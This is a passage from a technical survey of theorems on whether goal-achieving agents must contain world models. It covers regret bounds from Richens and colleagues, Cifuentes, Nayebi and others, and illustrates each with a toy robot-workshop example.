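An agent can have near-total regret and only a small model error because long goals magnify small mistakes. Suppose a robot in the original workshop believes that Fast takes it from the Dock to the Bench with probability 0.8, when the true probability is 0.7. It has to choose between 20 successes in a row and three failures in a row. It chooses the successes, since 0.8²⁰ is about 0.012 and 0.2³ is 0.008. The true chances are 0.0008 and 0.027, so its regret is 0.97. The extraction procedure would estimate the robot's belief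 as about 0.81, only 0.11 from the true probability.

The n^(−1/2) trend compares agents with different amounts of training. For any one agent, asking about longer goals soon stops helping, as these average errors from the experiments show:

| Goal depth | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
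| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The likely reason is that longer goals reveal the agent's own estimates more precisely, and those estimates are slightly wrong. The remaining error is about the size expected from estimating each probability by counting outcomes. The environment has 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 random steps sample each one about 100 times. If an outcome has probability 0.2, its frequency in 100 samples is typically off by about 0.03.

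The experimenters built these agents to learn a model and plan with it. The experiment shows that the procedure can extract a model from an agent whose worst-case regret is 1, but it does not test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one.

### Agents that randomise

Theorem 1 also assumes that the agent never randomises, but many learning methods produce policies that choose each action with some probability. Cifuentes extends the theorem to such policies if δ is below 1/2.

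The proof uses the same diagnostic goals. At a given k, let the better opening succeed with probability ½ + ε, and let p be the probability that the robot chooses it. The robot's overall chance of success is then at most p(½ + ε) + (1 − p)(½ − ε). This has to be at least (1 − δ)(½ + ε), which rearranges to

p ≥ 1 − δ/2 − δ/(4ε).

So the robot must favour the better opening whenever ε is greater than δ/(2(1 − δ)), which is 0.125 when δ = 0.2. In the earlier case with 20 trials and P = 0.35, ε exceeds this threshold at k = 5 and k = 8, but not at k = 6 or k = 7.

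Cifuentes takes the last k at which the robot is at least as likely to open with Slow as with Fast, and divides it by N. Here that gives 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35. The same reasoning limits how far this k can lie from the mean for any P and N, and an inequality on the tails of a distribution turns the limit into a bound:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) ).

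In the example, the bound is about 0.23. For a deterministic robot with the same δ and N, the proof of Theorem 1 gives a bound of 0.12. For any fixed δ below 1/2, the error still goes to zero as N grows, at the rate 1/√N. The factor L rises from 1.0 at δ = 0.2 to 3.9 at δ = 0.49 and grows without limit as δ approaches 1/2.

Cifuentes explains the condition on δ with a robot that decides every opening by tossing a coin. The two bets succeed with probabilities F and 1 − F, so the robot succeeds with probability exactly ½ on every diagnostic goal. Its regret is therefore at most ½, since no policy can succeed with probability greater than 1. The robot also behaves the same way in every workshop, so its openings give no information about P.

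No choice of goals can remove the condition, although Cifuentes says it is needed only because the proof relies on goals with two alternatives. Suppose a robot carries two tables, one for a workshop where Fast leads from the Dock to the Ditch with probability 0.35 and one for a workshop where that probability is 0.95. For each goal, it tosses a coin once and follows the best policy for whichever table comes up. (It doesn't need to remember the toss, because its earlier actions show which table it is following.) In either workshop it follows the best policy half the time, so its chance of success on every goal, however long or complicated, is at least half the best achievable. The same policy therefore meets the standard with δ = ½ in both workshops, and no procedure could determine from the policy which workshop the robot is in.

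Deterministic agents can't hedge in this way, which is why Theorem 1 holds for every δ below 1. For a randomising agent with δ of 1/2 or more, a theorem could recover at most a short list of candidate models. For example, a robot would need a δ of about 2/3 to hedge evenly between three very different workshops, so with a smaller δ, its policy might still narrow the possibilities to two.

### Average regret instead of the worst case

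Nayebi replaces the worst case with an average, and also allows the agent to randomise. The starting point is a lemma about a single bet. Let w be the probability that the agent makes the worse bet, and let the margin m be the distance between either bet's chance of success and ½. If the two chances add up to one, then

regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

At k = 5 the chances are 0.755 and 0.245, so m is 0.255. A robot that makes the wrong bet one time in ten has a regret of 0.1 × 0.675, or about 0.07. With the same error rate, the regret would be almost 0.1 if the bet were nearly certain and almost zero if it were nearly even. Low regret therefore rules out frequent mistakes on clear bets but barely limits mistakes on close ones. If we call a bet clear when its margin is at least γ, the lemma gives w ≤ regret/c(γ) on every clear bet, where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

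Nayebi also changes how the estimate is computed, so that one wrong answer has only a small effect. The new estimate adds up the probability that the agent bets on "more than k" for every k from 0 to N, subtracts ½, and divides by N. The old one used only the first k at which the agent switches. For the perfect robot with 20 trials, which opens with Slow for k from 0 to 6, the new estimate is (7 − ½)/20 = 0.325. The robot with the fault at k = 0 loses one term from the sum, so its estimate is 0.275, compared with 0 under the old rule.

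Now let δ̄ be the average regret over all transitions and all values of k, with equal weight on each. Nayebi's theorem says that the error, averaged over all transitions, satisfies

average |P̂ − P| ≤ t_γ/√N + δ̄/c(γ) + O(1/N), where t_γ = √( (1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ) ).

The bound has separate terms for close bets, where the margin is below γ, and clear bets. The proof assumes that the agent gets every close bet wrong. By Chebyshev's inequality, these bets all lie within t_γ standard deviations of the mean, so there are at most about t_γ√N of them, and dividing by N gives t_γ/√N. For the clear bets, the lemma limits the total probability of error, which gives δ̄/c(γ). The O(1/N) term comes from rounding.

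For γ = 0.25, N = 50 and δ̄ = 0.04, we have t_γ = 1.73 and c(γ) = 0.67. The bound is then 0.245 + 0.06, or about 0.31, plus rounding terms of roughly 3.5/N, or 0.07. The margin γ is only a device in the proof, so we can choose the value that gives the smallest bound. Here that value is about 0.155, which lowers the 0.31 to 0.28.

### An error that longer goals do not remove

As N grows, the first term of Nayebi's bound goes to zero, but δ̄/c(γ) remains because an agent can have low average regret while being completely wrong about a few transitions.

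Suppose the robot's memory holds the correct table for the original workshop except for one row. In that row, Slow always takes the robot from the Ditch to the Dock, when in fact Slow leaves it in the Ditch half the time. Two of the table's 18 entries are therefore wrong by 0.5, so the average error is 1/18, or about 0.056. On each of those two transitions, the robot bets wrongly for about half of all values of k, and as N grows, nearly all of those bets become almost certain to lose. Its average regret therefore also approaches 1/18. Longer goals don't reduce the error, because the robot uses the same wrong row for all of them.

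A better way of computing the estimate wouldn't help either. The same policy would be perfect in a workshop where Slow always frees the robot. Someone who has only the policy must give the same estimate for both workshops, so the average error will be 1/36 or more in at least one of them. An error of order δ̄ is therefore unavoidable, and Nayebi's δ̄ term can be improved only by a constant factor.

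The robot with the wrong row would fail to meet a worst-case limit. With 50 trials, for example, it would bet that Slow will take it to the Dock every time, and the chance of that is 2⁻⁵⁰. Because they assume such a limit, the theorems of Richens and colleagues and of Cifuentes can guarantee an error that shrinks to zero, but they do not apply to this robot.

An agent that knows nothing about its environment can also have low average regret and low average error. In an environment with |S| states, each row of the transition table has |S| entries that sum to one, so the average transition probability is 1/|S|. Suppose an agent always bets on "at most k", as if the transitions it is asked about never happened. It bets wrongly only when k is below the typical count, so its average regret is at most about 1/|S|. The estimate for every transition probability is 0, so the average error is exactly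 1/|S|. With 20 states, the average regret is at most about 0.05 and the average error is 0.05.

The constant agent shows how low δ̄ has to be before Nayebi's theorem is informative. Since c(γ) is always below 1, the bound is always above δ̄, so it can improve on estimating every transition probability as 0 only if δ̄ is below 1/|S|. The example's bound of 0.31 is no use in an environment with 20 states, where estimating 0 gives an error of 0.05. Nayebi also gives a sharper version, whose first part shrinks when most transitions are impossible, but the δ̄ part is the same. Averaging only over possible transitions would help, but the engineer would need to know which transitions are possible.

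The experiments of Richens and colleagues are consistent with this. Their agents learned from random actions, which probably spread the errors fairly evenly over the table, whereas Nayebi's theorem also covers agents whose ignorance is concentrated in a few places. The trend in their results was also fitted over a limited range of depths, so it can't show that the error would keep falling indefinitely.

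### Asking about one part of the model at a time

Another way to handle uneven competence is to prove only that the agent has a partial model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) studies robot arms that work on a range of related tasks. It proves that an agent that achieves a set of intended outcomes must have a partial model, covering the situations in which its actions do what it intends. Such a model has to predict what happens when the robot tries to pick up a block next to its gripper, but not when it tries to pick up one across the room. Under the paper's definition, an action can count as reliable even if it fails in a small share of the tasks.

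Lu and colleagues go through the environment one transition at a time, and guarantee the estimate only for transitions where the agent does well. Their goals differ slightly from the earlier ones. The agent has to choose between landing in the Ditch exactly r times and exactly r + 1 times. For a deterministic agent with regret δ below 1/2 on these goals, the error is at most

1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

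With P = 0.5, N = 50 and δ = 0.04, this bound is about 0.02, compared with 0.07 from the proof of Theorem 1. But its second part does not shrink as N grows, so Theorem 1 gives the smaller bound beyond about 2,100 trials. The second part comes from the choice of goals. Near the mean, r landings and r + 1 landings are almost equally likely, so an agent can bet wrongly for about δNP(1 − P) consecutive values of r and stay within its limit. Dividing this number by N gives an error of about δP(1 − P), which does not depend on N.

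The results compare as follows:

| Result | Required competence | Policy | Size of error | As N grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Regret at most δ < 1 on every goal | Deterministic | 1/√N; for small δ, δ/√N + 1/N | Goes to zero |
| Cifuentes | Regret at most δ < 1/2 on every goal | May randomise | 1/√N, with a factor that grows as δ nears 1/2 | Goes to zero |
| Lu and colleagues | Regret at most δ < 1/2 on goals about one transition | Deterministic | 1/N + δ | Levels off at order δ |
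| Nayebi | Average regret at most δ̄ | May randomise | 1/√N + δ̄, on average | Levels off at order δ̄ |

### Rare transitions

Even a perfect agent gives an estimate of 0 for a rare enough transition, so detecting rare events takes very long goals. Suppose Fast at the Bench has a one in a thousand chance of setting off the sprinklers. To tell this chance from zero, the engineer would need a goal with 693 trials, which has a depth of 1,387.

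Regret allows an agent to treat more probable events as impossible. With 50 trials, a perfect robot treats the sprinklers as impossible only if their probability is below about 0.014, but a deterministic robot with δ = 0.9 can do so even at 0.047. Richens and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of relative error. Their bound divided by P grows without limit as P goes to zero. They conclude that an agent with some regret or a limited goal depth can get by with a sparse model that covers the common transitions but omits some rare ones.

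Regret, as defined, also doesn't depend on how much harm a failure does. If the sprinklers would ruin everything in the workshop, a designer would want the robot to know about them, but it can do well on nearly all of these goals without knowing.

### What nobody has yet proved

For most of these bounds, nobody has shown how close they are to the best possible. Lu and colleagues call theirs tight when δ is small, and the range of wrong bets near the mean supports this for their own goals. But Theorem 1 assumes competence on every goal up to depth n, and its proof uses only a few of them. The other goals might allow a more precise estimate of P, and a lower bound would have to rule that out. Nayebi's 1/√N term is also loose for very good agents. With no regret, the new estimate is within 1.5/N of the true value, but the theorem still gives a bound of about 1/√N because its proof doesn't use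 any close bets.

For agents that fail as often as many real systems do, the guarantees are weak. If an agent loses 30% of the achievable success on average, Nayebi's bound stays above 0.3 however long the goals are. Cifuentes's theorem can still apply at δ = 0.3, but only if the agent stays within that limit on every goal. An average error also doesn't show which transitions are wrong. An average of 0.05 could mean that every transition probability is off by 0.05, or that a tenth of them are off by 0.5. A stronger guarantee for agents that often fail would probably need an assumption about where they fail, and none of these theorems includes one.

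## Agents tested on few goals or few environments

Theorem 1 assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, but most real systems have been tested on far fewer. A warehouse robot may have only one job. Testing an agent on few goals may leave parts of the transition table undetermined. A separate limitation is that an agent may have worked in only one environment, or a few similar ones. Even an agent that can achieve every goal in a single environment may not need to know what causes what.

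### How many goals the proofs use

As Cifuentes points out, the number of goals up to depth n grows doubly exponentially with n. The workshop has six state-action pairs, which form 64 possible sets, and the robot can be asked to reach each set now, next or eventually. That makes 192 basic goals and 36,864 sequences of two. A goal can consist of any collection of sequences as alternatives, so there are more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ ways to write a goal of depth 2.

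The proof of Theorem 1 uses only the diagnostic goals. Nayebi puts their number on the order of N|A||S|², where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. In the workshop with 20 trials, these are the 240 goals the engineer asks about.

A binary search takes fewer questions, but the robot still has to be competent at all 240 goals, because each answer determines which question comes next. If someone already knew where the robot should switch, two goals per transition would be enough. For example, opening with Slow at k = 6 and with Fast at k = 7 is right only if P is between about 0.33 and 0.38. Competence at a single diagnostic goal gives a single inequality for P. For example, if the robot correctly opens with Fast at k = 10, P is below about 0.52.

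### Goals with only two alternatives

There are few diagnostic goals, but each is unwieldy because it lists about a million patterns when there are 20 trials. Cifuentes proves that goals with two alternatives are enough. Each of these goals offers a choice between r landings in a row and N misses in a row, much like the unbroken runs in the simpler algorithm of Richens and colleagues.

For the robot with the worn wheel, where P = 0.35, eight landings in a row have probability 0.000225 and 20 misses in a row have probability 0.000181, so a perfect robot bets on the landings. Nine landings have probability 0.000079, so at r = 9 it bets on the misses. This switch shows that ln(1 − P)/ln P lies between 8/20 and 9/20, so P is between 0.346 and 0.365. In general, the error is of order log N/N.

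The same rate holds for a deterministic agent with any fixed regret δ below 1/2, if it is competent at goals about three times as long. Cifuentes thinks the limit on δ only simplifies the proof. Regret adds little error here because each extra landing multiplies the probability by P, so a fixed allowance for regret covers only a fixed number of values of r, however long the runs are. In the original diagnostic goals, neighbouring values of k near the mean have similar probabilities, and the number of values within the allowance grows like √N, so Theorem 1 guarantees only an error of order 1/√N for a fixed regret. For a perfect agent, the original goals are slightly more accurate, because the estimate k*/N is off by at most 1/N.

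The simpler goals have two drawbacks. First, they give an estimate of 0 over a wider range of P. The estimate is 0 if a robot prefers 20 misses to a single landing, and a perfect robot does this for every P up to about 0.106, compared with 0.034 for the original goals with 20 trials. Second, the robot's competence is much harder to observe. Even the best policy achieves the goal with r = 8 only about twice in 10,000 attempts, so an observer would need very many attempts to tell a good bet from a bad one.

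### A single reward

Harwood and colleagues go much further and ask what we can learn from a policy that is optimal for only one goal. Their goals are the usual ones in reinforcement learning, where each state has a reward and the agent tries to maximise total or average reward over time.

Suppose the robot is rewarded for time spent at the Bench. In the original workshop, always choosing Slow keeps it there 50% of the time. Choosing Fast at the Dock and Slow elsewhere raises this to about 52%, and none of the other six memoryless policies does better. What does someone learn about the workshop if they are told only that the second policy is optimal?

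Under the assumptions of Harwood and colleagues, who treat every possible transition table as equally likely at the start, the answer is exactly three bits. Swapping the effects of Fast and Slow at the Dock in any workshop changes the best policy only in its choice at the Dock. Swaps like this map the workshops where one policy is best onto those where another is best, without changing the volume they occupy. Each of the eight policies is therefore best in an equal share of all possible workshops.

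The other step is to show that ties are negligible. The difference in value between two policies is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The first possibility is ruled out by constructing an environment where one policy does better. Learning which policy is optimal therefore reduces the space of possible workshops to one eighth of its original volume, and log₂ 8 = 3. In general, the policy carries

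|S| log₂ |A| bits

about the environment. This holds for every reward that isn't the same in all states, and for discounted sums, sums over a fixed number of steps, and long-run averages. (If the sum covers only one step, the robot must have some chance of starting in each state.)

A deterministic policy without memory picks one of |A| actions in each of |S| states, so it can carry at most |S| log₂ |A| bits of information about anything. The theorem shows that, under these assumptions, every bit of the policy is information about the environment.

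This is still very little compared with the whole table. With 20 states and 5 actions, as in the experiments by Richens and colleagues, the policy carries about 46 bits, while the environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free transition parameters. The 46 bits rule out all but one part in 95 trillion of the parameter space, but spread evenly over 1,900 dimensions, that reduction shrinks the range of each parameter by less than 2%. Halving every parameter's range would take 1,900 bits, and therefore optimal policies for at least 41 different rewards.

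Two very different workshops can have the same optimal policy. Suppose that at the Dock, Fast leads to the Bench with probability 0.2 and to the Ditch with probability 0.3, while Slow leads to the Bench with probability 0.1, and both otherwise leave the robot where it is. If the rest of the table is unchanged, the best policy for spending time at the Bench is still Fast at the Dock and Slow elsewhere, as it is when Fast reaches the Bench with probability 0.7.

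The result also depends on the observer's starting beliefs. Harwood and colleagues extend it to any starting beliefs that stay the same when the actions are relabelled. An observer who already knows that Slow is the safe action doesn't have such beliefs, and may learn less from seeing the robot choose it.

The type of goal also matters. In any workshop whose table contains no zeros, every policy eventually reaches the Bench, so learning that a policy is optimal for the patient errand gives no information. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a policy gives if it is only within δ of optimal, and how this changes for policies that randomise or have memory.

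### Workshops that no average reward can separate

Adding more rewards doesn't always determine the table. Suppose a weak battery makes every command fail half the time, leaving the robot where it is. The Fast command now takes it from the Dock to the Bench with probability 0.35 instead of 0.7. Under any memoryless policy, the robot moves between places half as often but spends the same share of its time in each.

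Every such policy therefore earns the same long-run average in both workshops, whatever reward we attach to each place. Even if a robot were optimal for every such reward, its choices would be compatible with either workshop. Weakening the battery can bring the 0.7 as close to 0 as we like, so no procedure that relies on these choices can guarantee an error much below 0.35. The diagnostic goals avoid this problem because they specify where the robot must be on the next tick, and whether it gets there depends on its speed.

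### Competence with only some actions

The partial model of Khetarpal and colleagues covers only affordances, which are state-action pairs where the action reliably does what the agent intends. The environment must be communicating and have a state with at least two such actions, and the policy must be deterministic. Regret is the best achievable probability of success minus the agent's own. The probability that the agent's regret exceeds ζ on a task drawn from those of depth n must be less than δ.

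The error in the recovered model then satisfies, for every ε > 0,

Pr( |P̂ − P| ≥ φ + ε ) ≤ ρ^(nε)/(1 − ρ), where φ = ½√( (1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ)) ) and ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)).

For n = 50 and ζ = 0.04, φ is about 0.07. The probability that the error is 0.17 or more is at most 0.19 if the agent breaks the limit on one task in ten, and at most 0.0004 if it breaks the limit on one task in a hundred.

The agent has a narrow range of actions but a broad range of goals, because the task distribution must include all tasks up to depth n. A robot arm that can lift and push reliably but has been tested only on stacking does not meet this condition.

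The proof also assumes that failing one task doesn't make the agent more likely to fail another. This is a strong assumption, because one wrong row in a robot's table makes it bet wrongly for a whole run of neighbouring values of k. Excluding such failures lets Khetarpal and colleagues get an error that shrinks to zero with depth, whereas Nayebi's bound on average regret levels off. Khetarpal and colleagues' theorem therefore applies much better to an agent whose mistakes are scattered than to one that is consistently wrong about something.

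The experiments test whether a partial model is useful for planning. A language model predicted the results of moving three blocks on a simulated table. When the search considered only the moves that the language model judged possible, it found a reward after an average of 2.75 simulations. A search over all moves reached its limit of four simulations without finding one. This is a reason to build agents with partial models, but it doesn't show that competent agents already contain them.

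### Agents that cope with changed environments

An earlier theorem keeps the goal fixed and changes the environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that if an agent has low regret under a large enough family of changes, its policy determines an approximate causal model. A causal model has a graph whose arrows show which variables directly affect which, along with the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. It predicts what will happen if somebody intervenes, which a table of correlations does not.

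Suppose a program forecasts each morning whether the robot will skid that day, scoring 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In the workshop's log, oil on the floor and skids occur together on 40% of days, neither occurs on 40%, and each occurs alone on 10%. The oil may cause the skids, or the skidding robot may knock over the oil can. If someone keeps the floor clean, the chance of a skid falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in the first case and stays at 0.5 in the second. The program can forecast well both before and after this change only if its forecasts fit the true direction of cause.

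Richens and Everitt require good performance under all mixtures of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value or reversing it. A mixture applies one intervention with some probability and another otherwise. The agent is told which mixture applies and must respond without retraining, like a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. Coping with unannounced changes would be harder, so it would require at least as much knowledge.

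The proof uses the mixture at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose oil on the floor causes a robot to skid with probability 0.8. An engineer tells the program that with probability p the floor will be oily, and otherwise the robot will run on rails, where it cannot skid. The chance of a skid is then 0.8p, so a perfect program starts to forecast a skid at p = 0.625, where that chance reaches 0.5. The engineer divides 0.5 by 0.625 and recovers 0.8. The probability p plays the same role as the fraction k/N in a diagnostic goal, but it can take any value, so the engineer doesn't need long goals to get a precise answer.

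If the program's expected score may fall short of the best by up to 0.04, it can switch anywhere between p = 0.60 and p = 0.65, and the estimate will be between 0.77 and 0.83. The error is roughly proportional to the regret, and Richens and Everitt prove that this holds in general when the regret is small. They also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret under such changes. When the regret is above zero, the recovered graph may omit weak causal links.

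The theorem recovers only the variables that affect the agent's score, and it excludes a negligible set of finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the scores but never their average. It also requires that the best decision depend on the environment. Most importantly, the decision must not affect the environment in any way that changes the agent's score. The forecasting program meets this condition, but a robot driving around the workshop does not, because each action affects where it goes next.

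Richens and Everitt expected that the last restriction could be removed, and later work removed it. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that robust agents must have learned a causal model even when their actions affect the environment, and gives an algorithm that extracts causal knowledge from a source of optimal policies. Their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), also deals with such settings.

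These extensions make the theorem apply to many more kinds of task, but the number of changes an agent has to handle is a separate problem. The 2024 proof uses a continuous range of mixtures, and no real test could cover them all. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would reveal less of the causal model, but they do not work out how much less.

### New environments and new goals

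Suppose the robot's state now includes whether there is oil on the floor and whether the robot is skidding. The transition table gives the probability of each combination on the next tick, which is enough to plan for any goal. But the table may be the same whether oil causes skids or skids spill oil, so a robot can be optimal for every goal without knowing which is true. It needs that knowledge to stay optimal when somebody starts to clean the floor.

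Richens and colleagues give this argument for two abstract variables, X and Y, where X affects Y within a single time step. They conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

This conclusion depends on which changes the family includes. If only the robot's starting place changes, the robot doesn't need to know anything about oil. If mopping is one of the robot's own actions, the transition table already has entries for it, so goals that involve mopping can reveal its effect. The additional knowledge concerns changes that somebody else makes to variables in the state.

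Nayebi proves that even an exact transition table does not, in general, determine counterfactuals. For example, if Fast has just put the robot in the Ditch, the table doesn't determine whether Slow would have taken it to the Bench on that same tick. It gives the probabilities of each action's outcomes separately, but not how the outcome of one action is related to the outcome the other would have had.

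### A maze solver without a map

An agent may succeed in many different environments without a world model, as Altair's wall-following maze solver shows in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. In a maze without loops, following the wall takes the solver through every passage, at most twice each, until it reaches the exit.

A five-by-five grid has 557,568,000 mazes that connect every square without loops. One short rule, to keep following the wall on one side, solves all of them, so its success doesn't show which maze the solver is in. The same is true of larger mazes without loops. In a maze with loops, the rule can fail because a solver that starts beside a free-standing block of wall will circle it forever.

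How we score the solver also matters. The rule always reaches the exit eventually, but on the five-by-five grid it can take 47 moves to reach an exit next to the start. If the score depended on the number of moves, no policy could be optimal in every maze without some way to learn the layout.

Altair suggests enlarging the class of environments to rule out lookup tables, since a finite table has no entries for situations its author left out. This may not exclude the wall-following rule, which an agent can use unchanged in a new maze. The larger class excludes that rule only if it includes environments where the rule fails.

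### Which environments share a policy

In all these cases, one policy may meet the required standard in several environments. If two of those environments differ by d in some transition probability, no procedure that uses only the policy can guarantee an error below d/2 in estimating that probability. For a perfect agent tested on all the diagnostic goals, d is at most 2/N. For long-run average rewards, the weak battery shows that d can be close to 0.7. With only the goals that Theorem 2 covers, which concern the next tick, d can be 1.

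A record of the agent's behaviour may reveal even less than its policy does. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) distinguishes a model that predicts the environment under any actions from one that predicts only what a particular agent and its environment will do together. If a robot never uses Fast, its record is the same in any two workshops that differ only in what Fast does. If we also know that the robot is optimal, we can infer that using Fast would not have been better.

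For a small environment and a short list of rewards, we can work out the shared set directly. The policy with Fast at the Dock and Slow elsewhere is optimal for time at the Bench in exactly those workshops where it scores at least as well as each of the other seven policies. We can check these seven inequalities for any given table.

There is no general result yet for an arbitrary finite family of goals and environments. Such a result would describe exactly which environments the agent's choices fail to distinguish, and therefore which transition probabilities those choices determine and how precisely. Harwood and colleagues calculate the volume of each shared set for a single reward, but not how far apart two environments in it can be. Nayebi notes that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. For most finite families, nobody has worked out which distinctions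 those are, so we can't yet use an agent's good record on fifty tasks to list what its policy must encode.

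## Agents with limited observation, memory and computation

Richens and colleagues call the agent in Theorem 1 a "bounded goal-conditioned agent", but their definition bounds only its failure rate. The agent sees the full state at every time step, and its policy may be any function of the whole history, however much memory or computing time it needs.

Real agents see only part of their world, remember a limited amount and have limited time to act. Limited observation is a problem for the world-model theorems, because an agent may never see the transitions it is supposed to know about. Limits on memory and computation could help the agent-structure conjecture by ruling out lookup tables, which are the easiest way to behave like an agent without being built like one but are usually enormous.

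### A robot that cannot see

In a partially observed environment, each state produces an observation with fixed probabilities, and the policy can use only these observations and its own past actions. Theorem 3 of Cifuentes shows that the bound for randomising agents, with δ below 1/2, still holds in every such environment, even if the robot's camera is taped over so that every place in the workshop looks the same.

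With full observation, the best policy returns to the Dock after each trial. A blind robot can't do this, but it can choose Fast or Slow at random on every tick. Eventually it will choose Fast while at the Dock, and it will then land in the Ditch with probability P. Since there is no deadline, this random walk completes all N trials with probability 1, and every pattern of landings and misses is as likely as with full observation. A robot with a working camera can't do better, so the random walk is optimal after the opening move. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

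The blind robot tosses a coin because it would never start a trial if it always chose Slow, and it would soon get stuck in the Ditch if it always chose Fast.

Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and notes that all the reasoning happens at the opening move. The robot has to know which bet is more likely to succeed under a random walk, but it doesn't need to know anything after that.

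The second is that the goals refer to the real states. The robot can meet the goal "land in the Ditch at most seven times" without ever finding out. A blind robot never sees a landing, so it would have to know that P is 0.35 in some other way. Its designer could have told it, or it could have learned the number before someone taped over its camera. The theorem assumes that the robot bets well, regardless of how it came to do so.

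Cifuentes's third remark is that delay carries no penalty, and that the result might be false if it did. Suppose the robot had to finish its 20 trials within a hundred ticks. Each landing in the Ditch would use up time, and the amount would depend on how well Slow works there. The best bet would depend on several rows of the transition table, so the switching point would no longer isolate P.

Cifuentes also considers goals that mention only observations. If every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are. It is an open problem which transitions an optimal agent reveals in less extreme cases, but we can work out one case by hand. In this case, a warning light that is on in the Ditch and off elsewhere replaces the camera, and every goal mentions only the light and the robot's own actions. In the original workshop, Fast turns the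 light on with probability 0.3 from either the Dock or the Bench, and Slow turns it off with probability 0.5. If Fast at the Dock instead left the robot at the Dock 70% of the time, rather than taking it to the Bench, the light would behave exactly as before. The same agent can therefore be optimal for every goal about the light whether the probability of staying at the Dock is 0.7 or 0, so no procedure that estimates this probability from the agent can guarantee an error below 0.35.

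### Histories that a memory must keep apart

If goals are about observations, it is natural to try to recover the agent's predictions of future observations. In a partially observed world, these predictions depend on the past, so the agent has to remember something. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) contrasts this setting with earlier theorems, in which the agent receives its task, or the change to its environment, as an explicit input. An agent that sees only its own history has to keep any information about its task or environment in memory.

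Nayebi proves a bound on what such a memory can leave out. The bound uses tests, each consisting of a fixed plan of actions and a set of outcomes, such as "choose Fast, and the camera will then show the Ditch". The agent bets on whether the result will be in that set, and then the plan runs. The memory can take any form, as long as the past affects the agent's bets only through it.

Suppose the robot's camera works on every other tick, and consider two histories in the original workshop:

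- the robot saw that it was in the Ditch, chose Fast, and then saw a blank image;
- the robot saw that it was at the Dock, chose Slow, and then saw a blank image.

Both histories end with the same observation. After the first, the robot is certainly still in the Ditch, so if it chooses Fast again, the camera will show the Ditch with probability 1. After the second, it is at the Dock or the Bench, and Fast leads to the Ditch with probability 0.3 from either. The robot should therefore bet on the Ditch after the first history and against it after the second.

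A robot that remembers only the last image has to bet the same way after both histories. Its best option is to bet on the Ditch every time. It then has no regret after the first history, but after the second it succeeds with probability 0.3 when it could have succeeded with probability 0.7, a regret of 0.57. Its average regret is 0.29, and choosing by coin toss would increase that average.

Nayebi's Theorem 5 generalises this. Draw pairs of histories that end in the same observation, and draw tests at random. Let q be the chance of drawing a pair that the memory merges together with a test that calls for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least γ. Then

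average regret ≥ q × c(γ)/2, where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), as before.

In the example, the smaller margin is 0.2, so c(γ)/2 is 0.29, and the robot with the poor memory attains the bound exactly. The bound also implies that if the average regret is 0.04, q is at most 0.14 at this margin. The memory may still merge histories whose best bets are the same, or are opposite but both have small margins.

This result is about an agent's memory, which makes it more internal than Theorem 1, but it only establishes which histories the memory has to distinguish. A robot that records everything it sees satisfies the bound for every test, even if it never works out where it is. Nayebi gets a stronger conclusion by assuming that memory contains no unnecessary distinctions. As their regret goes to zero, any two agents with this kind of memory must have the same memory states up to relabelling, at least for the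 histories in the evaluation.

Another corollary concerns tests that fall into separate blocks, say some about the robot's position and some about its battery. Nayebi calls the result "informational modularity". The inequality implies that the memory must keep the distinctions each block needs, but not that the robot stores them in separate places, since a single number could encode both position and battery level.

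The tests also don't require the robot to choose how to move, because the plan in each test is fixed in advance. A forecasting program that has never controlled anything could therefore meet Nayebi's standard.

### Bets that reveal a probability

Nayebi's Theorem 2 bears on how much of the predictive state an engineer can read from such bets, because it limits how often the agent is wrong. The predictive state is the full set of probabilities that an observer would assign to future observations under each possible plan. If the agent's average regret over histories and tests is δ̄, the probability that a randomly drawn bet is clear and the agent gets it wrong is at most δ̄/c(γ). With δ̄ = 0.04 and γ = 0.25, this bound is 0.06. If half of all bets are clear, the agent gets at most 12% of the clear ones wrong.

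That limits mistakes but doesn't recover any probabilities. Nayebi's Proposition 1 shows that they can't be recovered in general, even from an agent that never makes a mistake. The proof uses an environment with four states, which we can picture as a sealed crate in the workshop. The crate contains red parts with probability r, and otherwise green ones. It opens on the next tick whatever the robot does, and the contents stay in view from then on.

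There are only two possible futures, all red with probability r and all green with probability 1 − r. The probability that a test succeeds is 0, 1 − r, r or 1, depending on which futures count as success. If r is above a half, the best bet is "yes" when all red counts as success and "no" when it doesn't. This rule is the same for r = 0.6 and r = 0.9, so an engineer can't work out which value is right from any number of bets.

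Every bet in the proof of Theorem 1 was also a choice between two alternatives, but the engineer could vary k there because Fast at the Dock could happen repeatedly. The crate opens only once, so Nayebi replaces the repeated trials with a choice between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known probability λ of success. The engineer offers the robot this choice at K equally spaced values of λ. The estimate is the robot's probability of preferring the test, averaged over those values.

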